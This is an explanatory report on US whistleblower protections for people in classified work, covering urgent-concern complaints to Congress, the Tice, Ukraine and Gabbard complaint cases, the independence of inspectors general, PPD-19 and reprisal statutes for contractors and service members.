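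The provision does not define "lawful". It protects disclosures to the committees in general terms and separately protects disclosures that follow the urgent-concern procedures. If following those procedures were the only lawful way to give the committees classified information, the general protection would add little for such information. That suggests Congress wanted to protect at least some direct approaches. But a government lawyer could answer that the general protection still covers unclassified evidence, and that giving anyone classified information without permission is unlawful. Interpreting "lawful" therefore raises the constitutional dispute again.

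Service members have a wider choice of whom to tell. The U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions*, in its text as of September 2025, bars anyone from restricting their communication with a member of Congress unless the communication is unlawful. It also protects service members who are preparing such a communication or whose superiors believe they have made one. But if a sergeant tells her own representative about a classified program, the exception for unlawful communications raises the same problem as the word "lawful" does for intelligence staff.

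Only the civil service provision expressly addresses classified information. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel rejected an argument that civil service law gave employees a right to disclose classified information to Congress. Congress has since added the provision in the table, which was in the U.S. Code as of May 2025. The Defense Department is not itself an intelligence element, so a civilian engineer there could be protected for telling the armed services committees about a classified fault in a weapon, if the disclosure revealed no intelligence sources or methods.

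That protection applies to information classified by "the head of an agency". Lower officials make many classification decisions, and a strict reading would exclude the information they classify. The protection also covers only agency employees and job applicants, so an engineer who does the same work for a contractor cannot use it.

None of these statutes entitles every member of Congress or every aide to hear classified information. Under executive branch rules, a member must have a "need to know", and an aide must also have a clearance. An aide in a member's personal office may have neither. Disclosing classified information to someone who isn't authorized to hear it may count as unlawful, and the whistleblower could then lose protection against reprisal. It is safer to leave classified details out of the first contact and ask the committee to arrange a secure meeting with someone authorized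 to hear them.

### Russell Tice and the special access programs

Finding someone allowed to hear the details is hardest with special access programs, because each has its own access list. Russell Tice ran into this problem in 2006. He had worked on secret intelligence programs for more than 18 years, and the NSA had fired him in 2005, according to Government Executive's *Ex-NSA official seeks avenue for sharing new allegations* (2006). On December 16, 2005, he wrote to the chairmen of both intelligence committees to say he wanted to report "probable unlawful and unconstitutional acts" at the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. He said the programs had "very little adult supervision, if any".

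Renee Seymour, who directed the NSA's special access programs, replied on January 9 that Tice had "every right" to speak to Congress, but that he should not testify about these programs because the committees' members and staff lacked the necessary clearances, The Washington Times (2006) reported. She told him to first give a statement of his complaint to the inspector general of the Defense Department or the NSA. He was then to follow the Secretary of Defense's instructions for contacting the committees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Would-Be NSA Whistleblower Can’t Get Congress’ Attention*.

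These instructions closely match the procedure in the 1998 Act, but they may not have worked for Tice. The NSA had already dismissed him, and Congress did not expressly open the procedure to former employees until December 2024. In February 2006 he told a House subcommittee that the NSA's inspector general was not cleared to hear about the program either, UPI (2006) reported. If he was right, the NSA had referred him to an office that could not receive his evidence. He could still have tried the Defense Department's inspector general, but the accounts of his case do not show whether that office had access.

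Senate committee chairman Pat Roberts never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists. House committee staff met Tice but concluded that neither they nor any member of the committee had the clearances to hear him. Tice said they told him he fell into a "gray area" between intelligence and military special programs, although they believed the intelligence committees should have access.

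The NSA's reason is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's account of the rules, in which members of Congress do not receive clearances as such. "Not cleared" must have meant that the executive branch had not given the members access to these programs. The President or a responsible official could have changed that by briefing even one member. Unless one of them did so, the agencies that Tice accused of wrongdoing could cite their own access rules to explain why their overseers could not listen to him.

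His case shows that a person can approach the right committees, stay within the secrecy rules and still find nobody who is allowed to listen. It does not show that the programs were illegal. The committees never heard his evidence, so they could not judge it.

The later statutes would solve only part of this problem. An intelligence employee is now protected from reprisal for a lawful disclosure to the intelligence committees, but this does not put those committees on a program's access list. For a military program, the people in Congress with access may be a few leaders of the armed services and appropriations committees, whom the intelligence statute does not name as recipients. The 2024 change lets people tell an inspector general about programs they had no authority to know about, but it does not excuse the recipient's lack of access.

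### Telling a committee only that a complaint exists

Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, as of September 2026, a person who has filed an urgent-concern complaint may tell the intelligence committees that they filed it, when they did so, and which inspector general has it. The right covers only those three facts, and using it requires nobody's permission. The complainant does not have to wait for a finding that the complaint is credible, notify the agency head or obtain security guidance.

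This right avoids most of the constitutional dispute because the notice need not contain anything secret. The reprisal statute for intelligence staff expressly lists this kind of notice among the disclosures it protects, so the meaning of "lawful" matters much less here than when an employee gives the committees the evidence itself.

The right to tell Congress directly extends only to the two intelligence committees. Someone with a complaint about a secret weapons program cannot use it to alert the armed services committees, even if those committees oversee the program. A committee also cannot tell from the filing date alone whether a decision is late, because the 14-day period no longer starts on that date.

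Still, a committee that learns of a complaint can press the agency for access to the program, which the complainant has no power to do. Its members decide whether to do so. Tice had told both chairmen that he had something to report, and one of them never answered.

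## Who can hold up a complaint: the 2019 and 2025 cases and the independence of inspectors general

Russell Tice could not find anyone in Congress with access to the programs he wanted to report. A complaint can also stall earlier, inside the executive branch, as happened in 2019 to a complaint about President Trump and in 2025 to one about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. In both cases the inspector general assessed the complaint within the 14 days the law allows, but it then stopped at the Director's office.

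Inspectors general are independent by law, but independence covers three powers: deciding what counts as a complaint, investigating it, and delivering it to Congress. An inspector general can have one of these without the others. The table shows who holds each power in the intelligence community.

| Power | Who holds it | How someone else can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a complaint is an urgent concern | The inspector general, alone within the executive branch since 2022 | The President can replace the inspector general |
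| Investigating it | The inspector general, who has a legal right to all relevant records | The Director can stop the investigation, and agencies can be slow to hand over records |
| Delivering it to Congress | The Director, who forwards credible complaints and gives security guidance on others | The Director can fail to give the guidance or restrict what Congress sees |

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

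In a phone call on July 25, 2019, Trump asked President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election. An intelligence employee who had heard about the call from other officials filed a complaint dated August 12 with Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community Inspector General. On August 26, Atkinson sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director, with a finding that it was an urgent concern and appeared credible.

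Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint to the intelligence committees. His office instead consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advised on September 3 that the complaint was not an urgent concern. At the time, the definition of an urgent concern covered only intelligence activities "within the responsibility and authority" of the Director. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that the President is not part of the intelligence community and that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity. It treated the complaint as a report of a possible crime for the Justice Department to consider. The department's Criminal Division reviewed it for a campaign finance offense and closed the matter.

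Atkinson disagreed. He pointed out that the Director's duties include protecting elections from foreign interference, so a request for foreign help against a candidate fell within them. He could not send the complaint to Congress himself, but on September 9 he told the intelligence committees that it existed, without describing its contents. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, issued a subpoena four days later. On September 24 House Democrats opened an impeachment inquiry, and the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. The next day the White House published its record of the call and the committees received the complaint, which became public on September 26.

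The Justice Department's reading had some support in the text, since people don't ordinarily call a conversation between two presidents an intelligence activity. But nearly 70 inspectors general asked the department to withdraw or change the opinion. They argued that Congress had given this decision to the inspector general and that overruling him would discourage people from coming forward. The opinion also made the seven-day deadline easy to avoid, because a Director who disliked a finding could ask another office for a different one.

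The House impeached Trump, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. That April, Trump removed Atkinson, telling Congress he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. Atkinson said he believed he had lost his job for handling the complaint as the law required.

### The complaint of May 2025

Andrew Bakaj, a lawyer for the 2019 complainant, also represents the person who complained about Gabbard, according to Klepper (2026), in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*. This complainant, who remains anonymous, works for a US intelligence agency. The complaint made two allegations, which Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, took from a letter to Congress by Christopher Fox, the current Intelligence Community Inspector General:

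- Someone restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes.
- An intelligence agency's lawyers failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department.

Accounts differ on whose lawyers these were. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) identifies them as Gabbard's. Fox's letter, as the complainant's lawyers quote it, refers only to "the responsible IC element's Office of General Counsel", which could mean another agency's.

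Several newspapers, citing anonymous sources, reported that the complaint stemmed from a call the NSA had intercepted, in which two foreign nationals discussed someone close to Trump. According to these reports, the complainant accused Gabbard of blocking the NSA from telling other agencies about the call. Newsday noted that the Associated Press could not immediately confirm the reports. Gabbard has denied any wrongdoing.

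Whistleblower Aid (2026), the legal nonprofit where Bakaj works, gives the fullest chronology in a letter dated February 11, 2026. It presents the complainant's side but quotes Fox's letter at length. The table combines this chronology with press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The complainant sends the inspector general's office a one-page complaint |
| May 21 | The complainant completes the filing, with classified evidence |
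| June 4 | Acting Inspector General Tamara Johnson finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot determine whether they appear credible |
| June 6 | The complainant learns of the finding and asks for security guidance the same day |
| June 9 | Johnson finds, on new evidence, that the claim about the restricted report does not appear credible |
| October 16 | Fox takes office as inspector general |
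| November 21 | The complainant's lawyers write to Gabbard to ask for guidance |
| December | Fox raises the matter with Gabbard, who promises guidance |
| February 2, 2026 | Gabbard's office tells Fox how to deliver the complaint, and the first lawmakers gain access to it |
| February 24 | Two senior Democrats write that the complainant still has no guidance |

Both before and after the new evidence, Johnson said she could not judge whether the claim about the unreported crime was credible. Under the statute, a complainant may approach the committees if the inspector general "does not find credible" a complaint, so her uncertainty was enough to allow this. Fox told Congress that the June 9 finding had "no legal effect" on the complainant's right to approach them.

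Johnson's office did not tell the complainant about the June 9 finding, although the statute requires notice within three days. The lawyers say they learned of it eight months later from Fox's letter. So the inspector general's office also made a mistake, but the mistake did not keep the complaint from Congress.

### Eight months without guidance

The missing security guidance kept the complainant from the committees. The inspector general's lawyers asked Gabbard's acting general counsel about it at least once a month from June. Fox attributed the delay to the complaint's complexity, the government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. The shutdown and Fox's arrival both came in October, so they cannot explain the delay before then.

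Complexity is a better explanation. Fox wrote that the intelligence report was the most sensitive his office had received with an urgent-concern complaint. The agency that produced it would ordinarily describe such a report only orally, and only to the Gang of Eight. His office knew of one earlier complaint, from 2020, that had to be delivered to Congress by hand.

The two sides blame each other for putting sensitive material in the file. Gabbard said the complainant chose to include it, although citing the report instead would have kept the complaint at a lower classification. Whistleblower Aid replied that the original page contained no compartmented information, and that the inspector general's investigators later asked for the evidence and said how to submit it. If that is right, the office's own request made the complaint harder to deliver.

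### Delivery, redactions and executive privilege

On February 2, the day The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence, Gabbard's office gave the inspector general instructions for delivering it, according to The Daily Beast. Fox's staff then hand-delivered it to the Gang of Eight, who could read it but had to return it and could not take notes. The other members of the intelligence committees did not receive it.

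These instructions were for Fox, and the complainant still had none, which explains how Gabbard could say she had provided security guidance while the complainant's lawyers said they were waiting for it. Gabbard's general counsel, Jack Dever, argued that the hand delivery satisfied the duty to notify Congress. Whistleblower Aid answered that the statute gives the complainant a separate right to go to the committees in person.

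The lawyers have the better reading of the statute, which lets the employee contact "either or both" committees and does not mention the Gang of Eight. Gabbard might still have argued that proper security practice limited this material to those eight people, since Fox's letter describes a longstanding rule to that effect. But she would have had to say so in guidance to the complainant, who could then have asked to meet the eight.

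Dever also warned Bakaj that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified information while briefing lawmakers. Bakaj had offered only an unclassified briefing by the lawyers, in a letter Whistleblower Aid (2026) sent to the committees' leaders on February 9. A whistleblower with less legal help might have given up at this point.

Lawmakers who had read the complaint disagreed about it. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, found it not credible and called it an effort by Trump's critics to undermine policies they disliked. His House counterpart, Rick Crawford, considered it an attempt to smear Gabbard. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said heavy redactions left him with questions (Klepper 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*). Bakaj doubted that anyone could fairly reach Cotton's conclusion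 from the redacted copy.

Members of the Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report itself. Gabbard's office replied that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", the President's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. Warner and Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called this unprecedented for such a report. They asked in a letter whether Trump had asserted the privilege himself and, if not, who had (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026).

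They argued that the privilege typically protects the deliberations of the President and senior advisers, and that the person the foreigners reportedly discussed was not a senior official. AlterNet's *Trump’s DNI blocked whistleblower claims about her from lawmakers* reports that Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told reporters that administrations rarely use the privilege against the Gang of Eight. Outsiders cannot judge the privilege claim without seeing the report. The claim would be stronger if, for instance, the report also described how the White House responded.

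### Gabbard's defense and Fox's disagreement with his predecessor

Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. In a February 7 statement summarized in the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said it had been in the inspector general's safe and never in her possession, and that she had first seen it about two weeks earlier. She said she had known about it in June but thought the matter was over once Johnson found it not credible. According to Fox's letter, she said her acting general counsel never told her the guidance was outstanding.

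Warner had accused her of missing a 21-day deadline. She replied that the deadline applies only to complaints that are both urgent and credible. She was right on the usual reading of the statute, and Whistleblower Aid conceded that the statute sets no time limit for security guidance. But this does not excuse the long wait, because the guidance exists specifically for complaints that an inspector general has not found credible.

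Gabbard's account of what she knew may also be true. The monthly requests went to her lawyers, who may not have passed them on. But she said she took "immediate action" when she learned of the problem in December, and lawmakers gained access only in February, when the press had already reported the story or was about to.

Fox doubted that Congress should have received the complaint under this procedure. He wrote that he would "likely determine" that the same matter did not meet the definition of an urgent concern if it came before him, but he considered himself bound by Johnson's decision. Under his office's reading of the law, a finding of no urgent concern ends the process, so the complaint might never have reached Congress had it arrived after he took office that October.

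### What happened afterwards

The public record does not show whether the complainant ever received guidance, or whether the committees obtained the full intelligence report. Bakaj had threatened to sue if guidance did not come by February 13. The statute bans judicial review, but he could have argued that the ban covers only an "action taken" by the Director and that Gabbard had taken none.

Gabbard announced her resignation on May 22, effective June 30, citing her husband's bone cancer (Associated Press, *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director*, 2026). Bill Pulte, who cut the office's staff, served as acting Director until the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in July (DiMolfetta, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*, 2026).

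Clayton now has the duty to issue security guidance. In November he took temporary charge of the White House cyber office in addition to his intelligence and AI duties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Someone complaining about an AI program he supervises could therefore need his instructions before approaching the committees.

### The gap that the 2022 reform closed

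The 2022 amendment that gave inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent closed the gap that the Justice Department had used in 2019. The amendment seems to have worked in the Gabbard case. Her office disputed the complaint's merits but did not try to overrule Johnson on its urgency, and Fox let the finding stand even though he disagreed with it.

Under the reform, the Director still controls the delivery of complaints. In 2019 Maguire needed a legal opinion to justify not forwarding a complaint that Atkinson had found credible. In 2025 the Director's office could delay a complaint without one, because the law sets no deadline for guidance. The Senate bill described earlier would address this gap by requiring inspectors general to provide guidance within seven days.

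A deadline would not settle disputes over executive privilege. Whistleblower Aid argued that nothing in the statute lets a Director use classification or privilege to stop a complainant from going to the committees. The executive branch could answer that its power to withhold comes from the Constitution, so Congress did not need to mention it and cannot remove it. The question also came up in 2019, but Trump published the record of the call before anyone had to resolve it.

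### The Director's power to stop an investigation

The Director can also intervene earlier, by prohibiting the Intelligence Community Inspector General from starting, continuing or finishing any investigation, inspection, audit or review. The statute that created the inspector general's office allows this if the Director determines that it is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". The Director must send the intelligence committees a statement of reasons within seven days, and the inspector general may send the committees comments on that statement.

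The Secretary of Defense has a similar power over the department's inspector general in matters that involve war plans, intelligence or other sensitive subjects. The inspector general must report any use of this power to the armed services committees and others within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to explain it. An advantage for someone on a secret weapons project is that the notice goes to the committees that oversee such projects.

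The power has a legitimate purpose, since investigators who interview people about a live operation may expose it. But an official could also use the power to stop an embarrassing inquiry, and courts are unlikely to question a judgment about vital security interests. As a safeguard, a Director who blocks an investigation has to explain the decision to Congress within a week. That requirement doesn't apply when a Director simply never answers a request for security guidance.

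This power does not let the Director withhold a complaint that the inspector general has already found credible. It is less clear whether the Director could use it to stop the 14-day credibility assessment, which might count as a "review".

When two inspectors general claim the same case and cannot agree on who should investigate, the question goes to the Director and the head of the affected agency, according to IC OIG. The office has asked Congress for the power to set binding procedures and choose a lead investigator itself.

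### Delayed access to records

Fox's office has a legal right to any record, however secret, but the delays described earlier weaken that right. He gave a detailed example in June 2026, at a closed House Intelligence Committee hearing on his office's effectiveness. According to *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), the case began when a private citizen accused an intelligence agency employee of crimes. The Director's office notified that agency and shared a draft memorandum, which someone leaked to the press. The agency's security staff then investigated only the Director's employees, and some agency officials later admitted they had known they lacked the authority to do so alone.

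In January 2026 Fox received an urgent-concern complaint about the agency's conduct. He asked several of the agency's offices, including its inspector general, for records. The inspector general's office said it was unaware of any "responsive documents", although it had been reviewing the same matter for eight days. When the 14 days ended, Fox had to rule on the complaint without being confident that his team had the necessary evidence.

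This is Fox's account, and because he did not name the agency, it cannot easily answer him in public. But if he is right, an agency can influence the finding just by responding slowly.

Fox said his office had received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years, or about ten a year. When he reviewed how the office had handled them, he found systemic delays and poor coordination. He blamed career officers who put loyalty to their agency above oversight and used tactics he called "delay, deter, deny". In his statement, he did not discuss the wait for guidance from the office of Gabbard, a political appointee.

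He asked Congress for criminal investigators with law enforcement powers, which many other inspectors general have. In one example he gave, a contractor looked up 159 people's security files without permission, and his office had to wait 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before interviewing the suspect. Such investigators would probably speed up cases like this. They would help less with an urgent concern, because the office has two weeks and usually needs documents more than arrests.

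### Who appoints and removes the inspectors general

Only the President can remove the Intelligence Community Inspector General, and he must give the intelligence committees written reasons 30 days in advance. Similar notice rules cover most other inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them by email without this notice. They included Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general. The total has since reached nearly 20.

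The emails cited "changing priorities", and Trump called such dismissals common. The administration's lawyers argued that the Constitution lets a President remove senior executive officials at will. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the notice law. She declined to reinstate the inspectors general because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Her ruling suggests that the law can delay a removal and make the President explain it, but cannot prevent it.

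In 2025 the administration also put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates inspectors general's work, Newhouse reported, and a White House budget office spokesman called inspectors general "corrupt, partisan". Critics say the result has been less scrutiny of the government. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes canceled reports, deleted web pages and the mass firings.

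Removals have continued. In December 2026 Mark Greenblatt, a former chairman of the inspectors general's council, wrote about the forced resignation of the Peace Corps' inspector general in *The Peace Corps Reportedly Didn't Like Its Watchdog's Sexual Assault Report* (Power & Principle, 2026). The Peace Corps does no intelligence work, but its head appoints its inspector general, as the heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency do theirs. Inspectors general appointed this way depend on the head of the agency they investigate.

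A Director can also influence the office through its staff. On May 9, 2025, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's office, where he continued to report to her, according to a Washington Post story that Whistleblower Aid quotes. The complainant finished filing 12 days later. Stephen Lynch, a Democratic congressman, said the appointment raised "troubling questions" about the office's independence. Gabbard's press secretary answered that Kirk was part of a transition team there and had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" by the existing staff. No public evidence shows that Kirk handled the complaint, but a complainant who knew the Director's adviser worked there might have hesitated to accuse her.

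Fox worked as an aide in Gabbard's office before he was confirmed as inspector general, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). As inspector general, he pressed her for guidance and upheld a finding he disagreed with, but he also told Congress that his own ruling would have kept the complaint from being an urgent concern. The law requires the President to choose an inspector general without regard to political affiliation, but it does not bar someone who has worked for the Director.

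### The Pentagon's changes in 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes to the military's complaint system on September 30, 2025. He said the inspector general process had been "weaponized" in favor of "complainers, ideologues and poor performers". He promised an end to anonymous complaints, repeat complainants and investigations that put careers on hold. The new policy called for quick decisions on whether a complaint was credible, and for inspectors general to track people who repeatedly made complaints without good evidence.

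Hegseth had a reasonable point about delay. An officer under investigation can miss a promotion even if the allegation is false, and a complainant with a strong case also benefits from a fast answer. But *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's actions would discourage whistleblowers. A rule against repeat complaints can deter someone whose first warning was ignored. Hegseth also had a personal stake, because the department's inspector general was then reviewing his use of the messaging app Signal. In December 2025, the inspector general found that he had broken department rules by sending nonpublic military information from his own phone.

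The announcement did not change the urgent-concern statute, which a Secretary cannot amend. That route hardly suits anonymous complaints, because the inspector general has to confirm that the complainant wants to tell Congress and report each step back to the complainant. The announced changes matter more for ordinary hotline complaints, which are the main route for military and civilian staff outside the intelligence elements. Only 11 of the 318 complaints that the Intelligence Community Inspector General's hotline opened between October 2025 and March 2026 were anonymous, though these may include complaints from people with the most to fear.

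### The new majority in Congress

In 2019, Schiff could issue a subpoena within days of learning that a complaint existed because his party controlled the House. In February 2026, Republicans chaired both intelligence committees and rejected the 2025 complaint, so Warner and Himes could do little more than write letters and speak to the press.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The committees' new leaders can then call hearings, subpoena the withheld intelligence report and ask Clayton whether the complainant ever received guidance. They can also hold up nominations in the Senate and put conditions on the intelligence budget. Either may persuade a Director sooner than a subpoena that takes months to enforce in court.

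A majority opposed to the President, by contrast, has reason to pursue complaints that embarrass his administration. Officials may then dismiss a sound technical warning as partisan, as Cotton and Crawford did with the complaint about Gabbard. Even with a more interested committee, an employee with classified evidence still needs security guidance from the Director.

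## Protected disclosures and forbidden reprisals: Presidential Policy Directive 19 and the statutes after it

Someone whose complaint gets past the Director can still lose their job for making it. The law forbids this only if the complaint was a protected disclosure, meaning a report of a listed kind of wrongdoing to a listed recipient. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 contained the first detailed definition for people in classified work. Congress has since enacted several versions, and the outcome of a case can depend on small differences between them.

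### The parts of a protected disclosure

For the main intelligence agencies, the current rule is section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. A report has to meet all of these conditions:

- The person reporting works for the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or another unit that the President has designated as mainly doing foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Employees of these agencies' contractors also count.
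- The recipient is a supervisor in the person's chain of command, a supervisor responsible for the subject, the agency head, an appropriate inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, or an intelligence committee or one of its members. The Director and the agency head can designate other staff to receive reports.
- The information concerns a breach of federal law or regulation, abuse of authority, mismanagement, grossly wasteful spending, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".
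- The person "reasonably believes" that the information is evidence of one of these things.

The disclosure must also be "lawful", a word that is open to dispute when someone gives classified information to Congress.

A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. Under civil service law, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew or could easily have found out could reach the same conclusion. Section 3234 requires the President to follow civil service procedures "to the fullest extent possible", so an inspector general would probably apply a similar test.

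Since 2022 the section has also ruled out several grounds for denying protection. A disclosure still counts if the employee made it orally, while off duty, long after the events, or to a supervisor who took part in the wrongdoing. It also counts if someone had already revealed the same information, or if reporting problems is part of the employee's normal duties, which matters to testers and auditors.

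The rules differ on how serious mismanagement must be for a report of it to be protected. In March 2022 Congress changed "gross mismanagement" to "mismanagement" in the statute on clearance reprisals and in the part of section 3234 that covers contractors. The part that covers government employees never had the word "gross". The directive and the general laws on federal contractors use "gross mismanagement", so a report about a badly run program could be protected under one rule but not another.

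### What the directive did in 2012

The text of the directive, The White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), contains two bans.

One of PPD-19's prohibitions covers jobs in the intelligence agencies, except the FBI. Officials may not take, withhold or threaten a personnel action because of a protected disclosure. Personnel actions include firing, demotion, transfer, pay decisions, performance evaluations and "a decision to order psychiatric testing or examination". Section 3234 does not list psychiatric testing, but it does include significant changes in "duties, responsibilities, or working conditions", which might cover it.

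The other ban covers reprisals that affect access to classified information. It applies throughout the executive branch, so it protects a civilian engineer at an Air Force laboratory as well as a CIA officer. The directive defines eligibility for access to include a "need to know", so a manager who removes a critic from a program's access list may violate the ban even if the critic keeps their clearance.

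Outside the intelligence agencies, employees take complaints about clearance reprisals and other job reprisals to different offices. According to the guidance page *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, complaints about a clearance go to the inspector general of the employee's agency. Most federal employees take complaints about other job actions elsewhere, usually to the Special Counsel. Someone whose managers demote her and suspend her clearance may therefore need to file two complaints.

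Under the directive, the inspector general reviews the claim and may recommend that the agency restore the employee, as nearly as practicable, to the position they would have held without the reprisal. Remedies can include reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees and compensatory damages, to the extent other law authorizes them. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but may reject it. An employee who has finished this process can request an External Review Panel, which also can only make recommendations.

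The directive states that it creates no right enforceable in court. It also protected a narrower set of reports than the law does now. Its list of recipients included no congressional committee, so it covered a report to Congress only if the employee used the urgent-concern procedure.

### What Congress added in 2014

In July 2014 Congress wrote the directive's two bans into statute, so a President can no longer remove them by revoking the directive. The ban on job reprisals is in section 3234 of Title 50, and the ban on clearance reprisals is in section 3341(j). Congress also added the intelligence committees and their members to those who can receive protected disclosures under section 3234, as DeVine notes.

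The 2014 text was weaker than the directive in other ways. It did not forbid threats of reprisal, and its list of recipients included the agency head but not an employee's immediate supervisor. Most people would first tell their own boss about a problem, but until March 2022 an NSA analyst who did so had to rely on the directive for protection unless the agency head had designated that boss to receive reports. Congress then amended the section to cover both threats and supervisors.

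The statute on clearance reprisals, section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code, still does not list the intelligence committees among those to whom disclosures are protected. It covers disclosures to supervisors, agency heads, the Director and inspectors general, and those made through the urgent-concern procedure. For other disclosures to Congress, it provides only that nothing in it authorizes action against an employee who "lawfully discloses information to Congress". An employee who goes straight to a committee therefore has clearer protection for their job than for the clearance the job depends on.

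The bans on reprisal are now in law, but their enforcement still depends partly on the President. Section 3234 requires the President to "provide for the enforcement" of its terms and gives employees no right to sue if that enforcement is poor. Congress wrote the External Review Panel into law in 2022. If a President revoked the directive, the bans, the duty to enforce them and the panel would survive, but the instructions that make each agency run a review process would need another source.

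The 2014 act also has a broad exception for summary dismissals. Several officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA, have special powers to dismiss an employee in the interest of the United States. The act's bans do not apply if the agency uses one of these powers and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days, so an agency could use the exception to remove a whistleblower. The directive is stricter about most of these powers. The official must personally determine that the ordinary procedures would be inconsistent with national security, and must promptly notify the inspector general.

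The law has changed little since December 2024, when Congress clarified which inspectors general may receive a disclosure. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which includes the intelligence act for the same fiscal year, lists no section on reprisal against whistleblowers.

### Contractor employees

The directive did not mention contractors, and neither did the bans that Congress enacted in 2014. The Director of National Intelligence partly filled this gap with Intelligence Community Directive 120, which carries out the President's directive. According to DeVine, it protects contractor employees from reprisals that affect their security clearances, but not from reprisals that affect their jobs. So until January 2018, these rules did not prohibit an intelligence contractor from firing an employee for reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general.

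The January 2018 law extended both bans to contractor employees. Section 3234 now binds company managers and agency officials. Contractor employees may also report to company supervisors responsible for the subject.

The company cannot carry out a reprisal at an agency official's request unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" that the official has authority to give. If the agency gives such an order to take someone off the contract, the company can comply without breaking the ban. This weakens the protection for anyone whose complaint is about the agency itself.

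Most other federal contractor employees have much stronger rights. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, protects reports to any member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement or a court, among others. Reports of mismanagement, waste or lawbreaking must relate to a contract or to the agency's funds, but reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety don't have to.

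A claim under section 4701 works as follows:

1. The employee complains to the inspector general within three years of the reprisal.
2. The inspector general has 180 days to investigate, or up to 360 if the employee agrees.
3. The agency head then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay damages and legal costs.
4. If the agency head denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the company in federal district court and ask for a jury. An agreed extension of the investigation also extends this wait.

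The court considers the case afresh. An employment contract cannot waive these rights. Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code sets up nearly the same system for contractors of other agencies, with an added clause that it gives nobody a new right to disclose classified information.

Neither law applies to any element of the intelligence community. Nor does either law cover a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence element's activities or if the employee discovered the problem while working for one. An engineer who finds a software fault while working on an Army logistics contract can therefore take a reprisal claim to a jury, while a colleague who finds the same fault on an NSA contract depends on the inspector general and the agency head.

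Some contractor employees may have neither protection. The general laws exclude work for all 18 intelligence elements, but section 3234 covers only the six agencies it names and any unit the President has designated. An engineer whose company works for a military service's intelligence arm could therefore be covered by neither if the President has not designated that unit. Government employees do not have this problem, because their exclusion from the civil service law depends on the same presidential designation. The ban on clearance reprisals would still protect the engineer, since it covers contractors of every agency.

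### Service members

The job protections in the directive and in section 3234 do not cover members of the armed forces, who have their own statute, section 1034 of title 10. It forbids reprisal and "restriction", which means trying to stop someone from communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general. Reprisal includes opening a retaliatory investigation. A superior who knows that subordinates are harassing a whistleblower and does nothing also breaks the law.

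The penalties are more severe than elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* (2020), a court-martial can sentence a service member who violates the statute to three years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge. A civilian manager who does the same faces administrative discipline.

A service member has one year from the reprisal, or from learning of it, to complain to an inspector general, who decides within 30 days whether to investigate. If the investigation upholds the claim, the Secretary of the service makes the final decision and must ensure that the service corrects the member's record. If the investigation does not uphold the claim, the member can apply to a board for the correction of military records, which may hold a hearing. After a final refusal, the member can ask a federal district court to review the decision, which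 most intelligence employees cannot do.

A service member's claim is harder to prove, however, because of how the rules treat the employer's main defense.

### The defense that the agency would have acted anyway

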